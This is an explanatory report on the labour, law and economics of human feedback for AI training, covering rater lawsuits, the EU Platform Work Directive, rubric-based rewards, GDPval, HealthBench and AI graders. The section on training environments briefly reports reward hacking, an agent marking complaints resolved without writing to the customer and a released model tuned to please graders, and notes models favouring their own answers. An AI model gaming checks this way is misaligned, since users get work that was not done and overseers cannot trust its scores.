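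The floor's labels look much better because raters agree more often and reviewers find almost nothing to correct, but they don't show that two in five customers would have preferred the warm letter. A strict rule suits questions with a right answer, such as whether the shop authorised a refund. Laux and colleagues also warn that rules can do harm where a variety of views is valuable. Raters on a floor apply the guidelines all day and may come to prefer the style those guidelines prescribe. Whether repeated labelling changes people's preferences is one of the open questions in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

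A crowd doesn't automatically solve this problem, because its raters may be younger or better educated than the people who use the model, and a majority vote discards the minority's view. A developer that wants to know how tastes differ has to keep the individual votes and find out who cast them.

Much disagreement between raters is also noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The original majorities on those prompts depended on people whose answers were unstable, though the remaining raters were not necessarily right.

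A buyer can separate some of the noise from real differences by showing raters the same pair again a few weeks later, with the order of the answers reversed. A rater who switches to the other answer probably had no strong preference. If two raters disagree and both repeat their choices, the buyer should check whether they have read the guidelines differently before treating either as wrong.

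## Lawsuits and laws on who employs a rater

Close supervision can improve labels, but it also makes a court more likely to consider a rater an employee. Employees have a right to the minimum wage, overtime and, in many cases, pay for training and waiting. American law also protects employees who organise, which is why GlobalLogic's raters could complain to the labour board. Independent contractors have few rights beyond those in their contracts. Companies that run managed floors usually take on the costs of employment when they hire raters, while crowd platforms keep their prices low partly by avoiding them.

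AlgorithmWatch quotes an estimate that people on labour platforms spend 7.8 hours unpaid for every 14.8 hours paid. If a rater in California worked those hours in a week at $20 an hour, she would earn $296 as a contractor. As an employee, she could also claim the state minimum wage of $16.90 for each unpaid hour, a further $132, if she was working or under the company's control at the time. Federal law would probably give her nothing extra, because it averages pay over the week and her average of $13.10 is well above the federal minimum of $7.25.

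### California's three-part test

California law presumes that a worker is an employee. A company that disagrees must prove all three parts of the "ABC test", which the workers' law firm King & Siegel sets out in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The worker must be free from the company's control (A), do work outside the company's usual business (B), and have an independent trade or business doing the same kind of work (C).

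To argue that it does not control raters, a platform can point out that they log in when they like, decline tasks and work for competitors. It can describe its guidelines as a product specification, like one any client gives a freelancer. Raters answer that the platform controls almost everything after they log in. It sets the price and the time limit, tests them in secret and can suspend them without a hearing. Their argument is strongest where software records the screen or deducts idle minutes, and weaker on a microtask site that only accepts or rejects finished work.

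The second part of the test is probably the hardest for a vendor to prove, because developers pay Scale and Surge for labels and raters make the labels. A vendor's best argument is that it runs software or a marketplace, and that rating is the business of the people it matches with developers. California courts rejected a similar argument from Uber in 2020. Voters then exempted app-based drivers from the test, but that exemption doesn't cover raters.

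The third part would be easiest for a platform to meet with a freelancer who already sells labelling or editing to several clients. A nurse with her own practice is a less convincing example, because her independent trade is nursing and the platform pays her to judge chatbot answers. Most generalist raters have no business of their own.

California exempts some licensed professionals, including lawyers, engineers and accountants, when they are practising their profession. Companies that hire them face an older test instead, which weighs many factors and is easier to pass. Expert marketplaces might rely on this exemption, but it is unclear whether an accountant who grades a chatbot's tax advice is practising accountancy.

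A vendor could strengthen its case on control by removing timers and monitoring software, but this would not help with the second part of the test.

### The suits against Scale AI

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier rater, sued Scale in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2024. He alleged that Scale had advertised $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to cut pay when tasks ran over time, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). King & Siegel add that he accused Scale of taking screenshots of raters' computers and moving people to lower-paying projects without notice. He also sued the staffing firm HireArt and several Scale executives. Scale disputed the claims.

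The two sides settled for $12.5 million before trial. The court has given preliminary approval, a step that comes before class members can object and a judge makes a final decision. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale, directly or through HireArt or a company called Smart Ecosystem, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. If there were 10,000 of them and the lawyers took a third of the money, the average payment would be $833, equal to about 49 hours at the state minimum wage. (Both assumptions are invented.)

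No judge decided whether McKinney was an employee, and Scale denied liability. King & Siegel interpret the payment as a sign that companies like Scale would struggle to pass the ABC test. That is plausible, but the firm also advertises for clients with similar claims. The payment is about 1.3% of Scale's 2025 revenue, and a company might pay that much just to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

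A settlement can also change how a company classifies its workers. San Francisco sued a gig staffing company over delivery drivers. In October 2026 the company settled, agreeing to pay $2.3 million and treat all its California workers as employees, according to Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees*.

In January 2025, a second wage suit against Scale followed McKinney's. ClassAction.org's *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action that six Outlier contractors filed that month over psychological harm from disturbing material.

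Chloe Agape's suit against Scale AI, filed in San Francisco on 9 May 2025, is unusual because she had been both a contractor and an employee. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that she started as a contractor in New York in November 2023, became an hourly employee in March 2024 and a salaried one that June. She says she did similar work in all three roles. She also alleges that Scale's time-tracking software missed meetings and phone calls, and that she got no meal or rest breaks even as a full-time employee. If she is right, she still had to sue to enforce the rights she gained as an employee. Scale said it would defend itself against "inaccurate claims".

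### The federal inquiry and the new federal test

The US Department of Labor had been investigating Scale, HireArt and the freelancing site Upwork since at least August 2024 for possible breaches of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. The department closed the inquiry in May 2025, an unnamed source told Reuters (Babu (2025), in *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*). An agency may close a case because it found nothing wrong or because its priorities changed, and Gazetteer SF notes that the Trump administration was loosening enforcement on contract work. The closure is therefore weak evidence of whether Scale underpaid anyone.

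On 19 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor announced a new rule for deciding who is an employee under that law. The test is whether workers are in business for themselves or depend economically on a company for work, according to the department's *Final Rule* (2026). WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026) reports that the two most important factors are the company's control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss.

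Raters' freedom to choose their hours favours the platform on control, but the second factor may favour the rater. The new rule closely follows one from 2021, under which people were more like employees if they could raise their earnings only by working longer or faster. A rater paid a fixed price per task is in that position.

The federal rule doesn't override state law, so the same person can be a contractor under one and an employee under the other. A federal judge in New Jersey reached that result in May 2026 for performers on Streamate, an adult webcam platform (McGrady 2026, *Court Dual-Classifies Streamate Talent as Employees, Contractors*). For raters in California, the state's ABC test will probably matter more than the federal rule.

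### Surge AI, Handshake and Mercor

Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers against Scale, sued Surge in the same San Francisco court on 20 May 2025. Both cases claim unpaid minimum wages, overtime, training time and business expenses, according to the firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers*. The Surge complaint alleges that the company deliberately misclassified its raters and gained a "major windfall in labor costs" (Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025)). No settlement or ruling on classification had been reported by early December 2026.

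Clarkson Law Firm suggests that people outside California may have claims under California law if their employer is headquartered in the state. The Scale settlement is narrower and covers only people who lived in California.

The dispute at Handshake is mainly about withheld pay. Contractors on OpenAI projects told Business Insider that Handshake had suspended them without warning between late December and January and refused to pay for finished work. McCormack Law Firm's *Locked Out of Work and Left Unpaid* reports that the company blamed slow task times and work from locations the contract did not allow. At least one contractor had reportedly sued over unpaid wages earlier, and another reportedly recovered money. Whether a worker is a contractor or an employee matters here because a contractor's claim depends mostly on the contract, whereas a California employer generally has to pay for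 hours worked even if it is unhappy with the result.

Mercor faces a larger claim, separate from the suits over its data breach. In *White v. Mercor.io*, filed in federal court in northern Texas on 8 May 2026, the plaintiff alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). An American employer pays 7.65% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes. These taxes would come to at most about $31 million on the roughly $409 million that Mercor's contractors received in the first half of 2026, or 15% of what Mercor kept. The true figure would be lower, because some contractors live abroad and Social Security tax stops above a certain income. Overtime and benefits would add to the cost.

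In June Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is a private procedure, and companies' contracts often require workers to bring claims individually. If 30,000 people are each owed $1,000, a class action is worth $30 million, but few lawyers would take one person's $1,000 claim. The decision on arbitration could therefore largely decide the case before anyone considers whether the contractors were employees.

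### The European Union's Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted Directive 2024/2831 in October 2024 and gave its 27 member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to "digital labour platforms", which it defines by four conditions:

- The company provides its service at least partly by electronic means, such as a website or an app.
- A customer requests the service.
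- Organising paid work by individuals is a necessary and essential part of the service, whether they work online or at a particular place.
- The company uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them.

Outlier and DataAnnotation appear to meet all four. Mercor probably does too, given its AI interviews and time-tracking software. A managed floor that relies on such software might also qualify, but its staff would usually be employees already.

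The Directive requires national law to presume employment once the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, and the platform then has to prove otherwise (Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026)). This presumption is weaker than California's, which applies before the worker has shown anything. The Directive also leaves the meaning of control largely to national law and the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, so two raters with the same contract could have different statuses in Italy and Estonia. For contracts that began before 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date.

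The rules on automated management are more definite, and many of them also protect people who really are self-employed. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that platforms must tell workers about their automated systems and let them contest decisions. Under the Directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan data labeller, needed months to regain her Appen account, whereas a rater in the EU would have a legal deadline for the platform's reply.

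The Directive also bars platforms from collecting personal data while a person is neither working nor offering to work, and from processing private conversations or data about a person's emotional state. Platforms can still use time-tracking software within those limits.

Raters often reach a platform through a recruiter or staffing agency. The Directive requires member states to give people hired through such intermediaries the same level of protection as those who contract directly with the platform. States can do this by making the platform and the intermediary jointly liable for what a worker is owed, but the Directive requires joint liability only "where appropriate". Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) argue in *Employees without Employers* that a ban on subcontracted labour would help in German food delivery. A similar ban in data work would remove the agencies between raters and vendors,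 but vendors would lose a quick way to recruit for short projects.

Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement the EU law on gig workers' rights (Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December (Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász (2026)) lists with the other three. About half of the remaining countries were debating legislation, and France was still drafting its law. Germany's upper house had recently had to ask the government for a draft.

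### When the vendor is outside the Union

Suppose a woman in Milan rates answers for a platform in San Francisco. The Directive covers her because it applies to platform work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based and whatever law the contract names. If an Italian court finds that the facts indicate control, the platform has to prove that she is self-employed. EU rules generally let employees sue a foreign employer in the country where they usually work. She might still have trouble collecting any money the court awards if the company has no assets in Europe.

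Her colleague in Berlin is in a weaker position for now. A directive binds governments, so a worker generally can't enforce it directly against a private company until it becomes national law. German courts should interpret existing law in line with the Directive where they can. He could also try to sue the German government for losses caused by the delay, but such a lawsuit is slow and uncertain.

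The new rules also exclude many raters because of where they work. A rater in Nairobi isn't covered even if the vendor and the developer are both European. Nor is someone there who works through a rented German account, although the platform's records would show work in Germany. Platforms may respond to the rules by accepting fewer people from the EU. Scale's sudden closure of Remotasks in several countries shows how quickly a platform can leave, since it doesn't have to close an office or give notice.

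The Directive puts most of its duties on the platform and its intermediaries. It does not make the developer that buys the labels an employer.

### Meta and the Kenyan moderators

Courts in Kenya have gone further towards holding the client responsible, though their rulings concern content moderators who reviewed harmful Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, not people who rated AI answers.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over working conditions and over being dismissed after he tried to organise colleagues. Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no authority over it because it was a foreign company that did not operate there. In February 2023 the Employment and Labour Relations Court in Nairobi refused to remove Meta from the case.

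The more important ruling for other clients came that June, in a case brought by 184 moderators who were losing their jobs. Judge Byram Ongaya provisionally found that Meta was their principal employer and Sama was its agent, because Meta had supplied the work, set the performance standards and provided the digital workspace. Meta appealed in both cases. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could go ahead against Meta, but it did not decide whether Meta owed the workers anything.

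Sama's decision to close makes that question more urgent. Creditors may divide what is left of the company before a court awards the workers anything, and Meta may then be the only defendant able to pay.

The same reasoning could apply to a developer that buys preference labels from a Kenyan floor. Suppose a developer writes the guidelines, has raters work in its own software, sets an accuracy target and orders 75 people for three shifts. By Judge Ongaya's criteria, it looks much like the raters' employer. A developer would have a better defence if it sent prompts and answers to a vendor, paid for usable labels and let the vendor choose the software, staff and pace, although it would still be supplying the work. The ruling is provisional and applies only in Kenya. A developer using a floor in India or the United States would face different tests.

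Developers that want to avoid liability therefore have a reason to limit contact with their raters, which could make the labels worse. A cautious lawyer might advise against the chat room, office hours and video calls that OpenAI used in its summary project.

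## From comparing answers to writing rubrics: how the work per label grew

A rater who worked on Llama 2 in 2023 read a conversation of several hundred words and chose between two replies. Two years later, OpenAI asked professionals to judge spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering drawings. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that they took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a given task. Other professionals wrote rubrics instead of comparing answers, and a model used the rubrics to grade.

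### Why better models need different raters

An early chatbot made mistakes that any attentive reader could catch, such as ignoring half of the question. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and more of them are the kind that only a pharmacist or a tax accountant would notice. Suppose one of two answers contains an error, a rater notices it with probability d, and she picks at random when she misses it. Her chance of choosing the better answer is

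p = d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2

A label's value in training is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², which here equals d². A generalist who notices four errors in five produces labels worth 0.64. If the model improves until she notices only one in five, her labels are worth 0.04, and the developer needs 16 times as many labels for the same effect. An expert at $85 an hour costs 5.7 times as much as a generalist at $15. If both work at the same speed, the expert is the better buy once she notices errors 2.4 times as often as the generalist (the square root of 5.7).

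The calculation overstates the generalist's accuracy, because people who miss an error tend to choose the longer or more fluent answer instead of picking at random. If she notices one error in five and chooses the flawed answer in 70% of the other cases, she is right only 44% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). Buying more of her labels would then teach the model to make such errors.

Long answers also take longer to check. A rater who could finish 96 five-minute comparisons in a day can finish only four that take 109 minutes each. If she records only a preference, the developer learns which answer was better but not how bad the other one was.

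Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts about cases in which GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had lost to a human professional. Preference labels would record each of these cases as the same loss. The experts judged the model's work catastrophic in about 3% of their ratings, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. They judged it bad in about 26%, usable but weaker in nearly half, and better than the professional's in 23%.

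### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well models answer questions about health. It contains 5,000 conversations and drew on 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians' rubrics contain about 48,500 criteria, an average of nearly ten per conversation and about 185 per physician.

In an invented example, a parent writes that a baby has a fever. A physician might write criteria that award points for asking how old the baby is and for naming the temperature at which to see a doctor, and that take points away for suggesting a medicine that is unsafe for infants. A model then judges separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the answer's total points divided by the maximum possible. An answer that earns 14 of 20 possible points and loses six for the medicine scores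 40%.

If each criterion took a physician five minutes to write and check (also an invented figure), the whole set would take about 4,000 hours, or about 15 hours per physician. This excludes the time needed to write conversations, train the physicians and settle disagreements.

According to the survey, the best models doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average. They remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information. Raters comparing pairs of typical answers might see few such cases, but a physician worried about a particular failure can write a criterion that tests for it.

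Rubrics also stay useful for longer than comparisons. Meta needed new comparisons every week for Llama 2 because each new model wrote different answers. A criterion about a baby's age applies to any model's answer. OpenAI (2026) was still reporting HealthBench results in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra, 16 months after HealthBench was released. This longer life benefits the developer but leaves physicians with less repeat work.

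### GDPval

While HealthBench tests conversations, OpenAI's GDPval tests finished pieces of work from 44 occupations that people do mostly on a computer. The occupations come from nine sectors of the American economy, and their workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

OpenAI required at least four years' experience in the occupation and a record of promotion or recognition. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one applicant in ten got to contribute tasks. Those who did had an average of 14 years' experience, and their former employers included Goldman Sachs, Massachusetts General Hospital and the US Air Force. The paper thanks "vendor partners" but doesn't name them.

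Each expert wrote a request based on real work, usually attached reference files, and produced the finished result. OpenAI's models screened the submission for problems, such as a task that seemed to need only five minutes' work, but the expert could ignore the feedback. A generalist reviewer then checked the submission against the project's rules. A second reviewer, from the same occupation as the expert, checked that a colleague could complete the task with the material provided, and a third worked with the expert until the submission was good enough. Each task received at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

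OpenAI's researchers first reviewed every task themselves. They then trained the best authors as reviewers and the best reviewers as lead reviewers, who helped choose and coach others. The experts worked on a short project, but their hierarchy was much like that of an Indian annotation floor.

It is hard to tell how long the tasks take. The paper's main text gives an average of seven hours, but its summary table for the full set gives 8.6, with a median of four and a maximum of 605. For the 220 public tasks, the paper gives 6.7 hours in one place and 9.5 in another. All of these figures are based on experts' estimates, which reviewers checked, not on measured times. For the same 220 tasks, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a median of 2.34 hours, while OpenAI's table gives a median of five.

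A difference this large matters to anyone who sells this work at a fixed price. A vendor that assumed 2.34 hours at $85 an hour would offer $199. A contractor who needed five hours would then earn about $40 an hour.

To grade a model, experts from the relevant occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled results, then ranked the results and explained their choices. The graders were experienced and wrote long explanations, but two experts agreed only 71% of the time, counting it as half agreement when one picked a winner and the other called a tie. OpenAI's raters had agreed about as often on short answers in 2022. Experience and time can make a judgement better informed, but experts can still disagree about what good work looks like.

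For each model, OpenAI took three results per task and had three experts grade each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. At the first-time average of 109 minutes, this is almost 3,600 hours, or about $170,000 at the median wages that the paper uses. The real total was probably lower, because people grade faster when they already know the task. Even at one hour per comparison, grading the seven models in the paper would have taken about 14,000 hours, more than the roughly 11,400 hours needed to do all 1,320 tasks once.

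Rubrics avoid much of this repeated grading. The data company Snorkel AI made 83 further tasks for *Joules-to-GDP*, each with a rubric. The tasks cover 36 occupations that GDPval lacks. They are more demanding, with a median of four hours' work and six reference files, compared with 2.34 hours and one file for GDPval's public tasks.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

A developer can use the same kind of rubric to train a model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI. Each of their rubrics had between seven and 20 criteria, and each criterion had a weight of 1.0 if it was essential, 0.9 if it guarded against a common pitfall, 0.7 if it was important and 0.3 if it was optional. A second model, the judge, decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was

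reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

The table applies these weights to four versions of the letter about the late parcel. A is the short letter that gives the date, and B is the warmer one that promises a refund. C is long but promises nothing, and D is short but leaves out the date.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the parcel will arrive on Thursday | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
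| Promises nothing the shop has not agreed to | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apologises for the delay | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has fewer than 100 words | 0.3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.59** | **0.90** | **0.66** |

The average reward is 0.78. Gunjal and colleagues used a training method called GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. It would make letters like A and C more likely and letters like B and D less likely. In the experiment, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and no person had to read any of them.

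Whoever sets the weights makes decisions that a rater would otherwise make case by case. D scores higher than B, although a customer might well prefer B because it says when the parcel will come. If the unauthorised promise had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.9, B would score 0.74 and D 0.57. A rubric can also leave something out. A letter that blamed the customer for the delay could still get full marks on all four criteria.

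The model improved more when the judge read the criteria and gave the whole answer a single mark from 1 to 10 than when the points for each criterion were added up. On HealthBench, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher than one trained with a judge that had no rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. This makes the work expensive, because a developer can't hire a few experts to write one good rubric for medicine and use it for every medical prompt.

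### What a training environment adds

A rubric can grade a finished letter, but an AI agent that handles the whole complaint also has to look up the order, check the refund policy and change the right record. It can practise these steps in a training environment, which starts in a fixed state, such as a copy of the shop's order system with invented customers. The agent receives a task and uses the software as an employee would. A program then checks what changed, a rubric covers what the program can't check, and the environment resets for the next attempt.

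Almost all the human work moves to the preparation. In an invented example, programmers spend 400 hours copying the order system, customer-service experts spend 600 hours writing 200 tasks, and testers spend 200 hours looking for ways to cheat. That is six hours per task. If the agent then tries each task 16 times in each of ten rounds of training, it makes 32,000 scored attempts. The human work comes to just over two minutes per attempt, which can be less than the time it takes to compare two short answers.

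A single score at the end of a long task gives the model little information about which step went wrong. An agent that found the right order and read the right policy but refunded the wrong amount gets the same zero as one that did nothing. Experts can help by writing criteria for the intermediate steps. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. "Dense" means that the model receives many partial scores instead of one final score.

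The testers matter because training strengthens whatever earns points. If the program checks only that the complaint is marked as resolved, the agent can learn to mark it as resolved without writing to the customer. Such problems can survive into released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits what one would expect from a model trained against imperfect graders.

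### The same hours, far fewer people

A simple formula gives the amount of human work that an order requires:

rater-hours = items × hours per item × raters per item ÷ share accepted

One million comparisons at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, assuming one rater per item and no rejected work. Writing 10,000 rubric tasks at eight hours each would take 80,000 hours. If each person worked 20 hours a week for four weeks, the comparisons would need about 1,040 people and the rubric tasks 1,000.

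Almost any careful reader can join the first group, and someone who leaves is easy to replace. The second group is harder to recruit. If the 10,000 tasks cover GDPval's 44 occupations equally, the developer needs about 23 people from each, and a lawyer can't replace a pharmacist. At GDPval's acceptance rate of less than 10%, recruiting 1,000 experts takes more than 10,000 applicants. This helps explain why vendors such as Mercor interview far more people than they employ.

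Acceptance rates also differ, because a rubric task can fail in more ways than a comparison. The request may be unclear, the files incomplete or a criterion wrong. If the buyer accepts 90% of comparisons, the first order grows to about 93,000 hours. If it accepts 50% of rubric tasks, the second order doubles to 160,000 hours, and the developer needs 46 people from each occupation instead of 23. In practice, reviewers repair many tasks instead of rejecting them, so the extra work shifts to review. If each of GDPval's roughly 6,600 reviews took as long as a first grading, they took about 12,000 hours in total, slightly more than the work in the tasks themselves.

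Vendors rarely publish prices per task, but wages reported elsewhere allow a rough estimate. At $15 an hour, a rater earns $1.25 for a five-minute comparison. At Mercor's reported average of $85 an hour, an expert earns $680 for an eight-hour task. If the vendor keeps a third of the price in both cases, the developer pays about $1.90 for the comparison and $1,020 for the task. The two orders then cost $1.9 million and $10.2 million, although they take almost the same number of hours. Estimates of the hours per expert task differ widely, so the true price of a task could be far from $1,020.

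### Where models replace raters

One way for developers to buy less of this work is AI feedback, in which a model compares the answers. The developer gives the model written principles and two answers, then uses its choice as a label. Anthropic began doing this in 2022 for harmlessness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. People choose the principles and check samples, so a few specialists can replace many raters.

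Models can write rubrics too. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model in several ways on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on another 1,000.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric and no reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
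| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The gap between the last two rows is too small to show that models write better rubrics than physicians. But it does suggest that a developer can pay experts to write or approve a good answer and have a model write the criteria. For many tasks, that would save only part of the experts' time.

The experiment may overstate how far this can go, because a model with seven billion parameters was learning from rubrics written by a much stronger model. A developer training its most capable model has no stronger one to write the rubrics, and rubrics written by the model itself may leave out what it hasn't learned.

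Where automatic checks work, they cut demand for human raters the most. A set of tests can check any number of programs, and a proof checker can verify a mathematical argument that few people could follow. But a correct final answer can come from bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise false steps in mathematics that a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports an experiment in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

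Someone also has to decide what to check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that AI can take over research tasks whose scores are easy to verify, while people still choose which scores are worth raising. Some data companies now sell AI research tasks of this kind, so automatic checking creates a market for new tasks even as it removes some human work.

AI graders are the most direct substitute for the experts who graded GDPval. OpenAI trained one on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. By the (2p − 1)² measure, using the paper's unrounded figures, a developer would need about 1.8 automated grades to replace one expert grade. Since an expert grade costs $86 in wages, the automated grader looks much cheaper.

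However, that calculation assumes the grader's mistakes are random. The grader agreed less with experts on strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own answers. Collecting more grades can't average out such a bias. The grader also could not handle 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that required the internet. OpenAI still recommends expert grading.

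The gap between models and people is wider on harder judgements. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The authors estimate that researchers would agree with the labels on 77% of the 92 pairs of proposals in the final test. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60%.

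With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. It did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so greater general ability doesn't seem to guarantee better judgement of this kind.

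The researchers who judged proposals in this study also agreed little at first, with estimated agreement of only 53% before discussion. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that they made after discussion and felt strongly about, and to 77% when the two proposals also had to be at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's judgements with those of the other pair, which had not taken part in the conversation, so these figures don't measure agreement between people who had talked to each other. Some of the disagreements had come from misreading a proposal. These results are evidence for letting raters talk, as they can on a floor, although the study didn't separate the effect of discussion from that of confidence.

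An AI grader's standards can also depend heavily on its instructions. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the open model Llama 3.3 approved every research proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4% of the weak ones. When told to be more aggressive, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones. To find the right instructions, a developer has to compare the grader's judgements with those of experts, which requires some expert labels, though far fewer than if experts graded everything.

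### When a model has learned a field

A new task is useful for training mainly if the model sometimes fails it. Suppose an accountant paid $85 an hour needs eight hours to write a task. If the model fails half of her tasks, each useful one takes 16 hours and costs $1,360. If it fails one in 20, each useful one takes 160 hours and costs $13,600. The model's failure rate plays the same role in the capacity formula as the share accepted.

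Demand for experts can therefore grow while a model is learning their field, because each remaining weakness takes longer to find. Demand falls when the next weakness costs more to find than the developer gains by fixing it. The growth fits what Mercor's contractors described, such as the later projects that paid only for questions the model got wrong. There is less evidence for the fall, because developers don't announce when they have finished training a model in a field such as accounting.

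Elon Musk's company xAI is the clearest public example of a developer changing which raters it wants. It employed its raters directly and called them AI tutors. By September 2025 the team had about 1,500 people and was the largest in the company. xAI had added about 700 of them since February, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), and advertised pay of $45 to $100 an hour.

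On 12 September xAI dismissed about 500 tutors by email. It wrote that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions" and that it would expand its team of specialists (The Week, 2025). Shortly before, tutors had taken skills tests meant to determine their future roles (The Decoder, *xAI cuts 500 jobs*). The dismissed tutors lost access to the company's systems at once, but xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, whichever came first.

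Paying 500 people $45 an hour, 40 hours a week, for the 11 weeks to the end of November would cost $9.9 million. The true figure was probably lower, because some contracts ended sooner and generalists may have earned less. In-house employment gave the tutors a few weeks' protection but didn't save their jobs when the company wanted different skills.

When reporters asked for comment, xAI pointed to its recruitment of specialists, according to Business Recorder's *Musk’s xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). It had said it would immediately expand that team tenfold. In early 2026 it was recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians, but by June it had paused hiring for specialists too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). A few days later the team still had hundreds of experts, Bloomberg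 Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports. If xAI had started with 100 or more specialists, it never reached its target.

None of this shows that Grok had learned what the specialists could teach it. The company was also changing the team's management, and it may have wanted to save money or buy from outside vendors. Mercor's revenue doubled between the spring and June that year, so the pause at xAI was not part of a general fall in demand for experts.

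Models also still had much to learn about ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

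## What the accounts of outsourcing companies show about demand

If developers now want specialists more than generalists, the companies that run managed floors should be losing AI work, or at least growing more slowly than the expert marketplaces. Most vendors of preference data are private and choose which figures to release, but a few outsourcing companies are publicly traded and must publish their revenue, costs and profit. Their quarterly figures are unaudited, but executives can face lawsuits and penalties for misstating them.

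TaskUs, a Texas company with about 64,400 staff at the end of March 2026, publishes some of the most useful accounts. It reports revenue separately for outsourced customer support, content moderation and AI work. Offices in the Philippines bring in 53% of its revenue, and those in India and the United States bring in 13% each.

### Growth at TaskUs

TaskUs's AI Services line covers data annotation, model training, evaluation and related support. Its revenue was $61.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36.1% from a year earlier, according to TaskUs (2026) and The Motley Fool's *TaskUs (TASK) Q1 2026 Earnings Transcript* (2026). In the second quarter it was $66.1 million, up 25.8%. The line accounted for about a fifth of the company's revenue in each quarter.

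The table compares this growth with that of Trust and Safety, the line that includes content moderation and checks for financial crime.

| Period | AI Services, change on a year earlier | Trust and Safety, change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | +63.7% | +26.2% |
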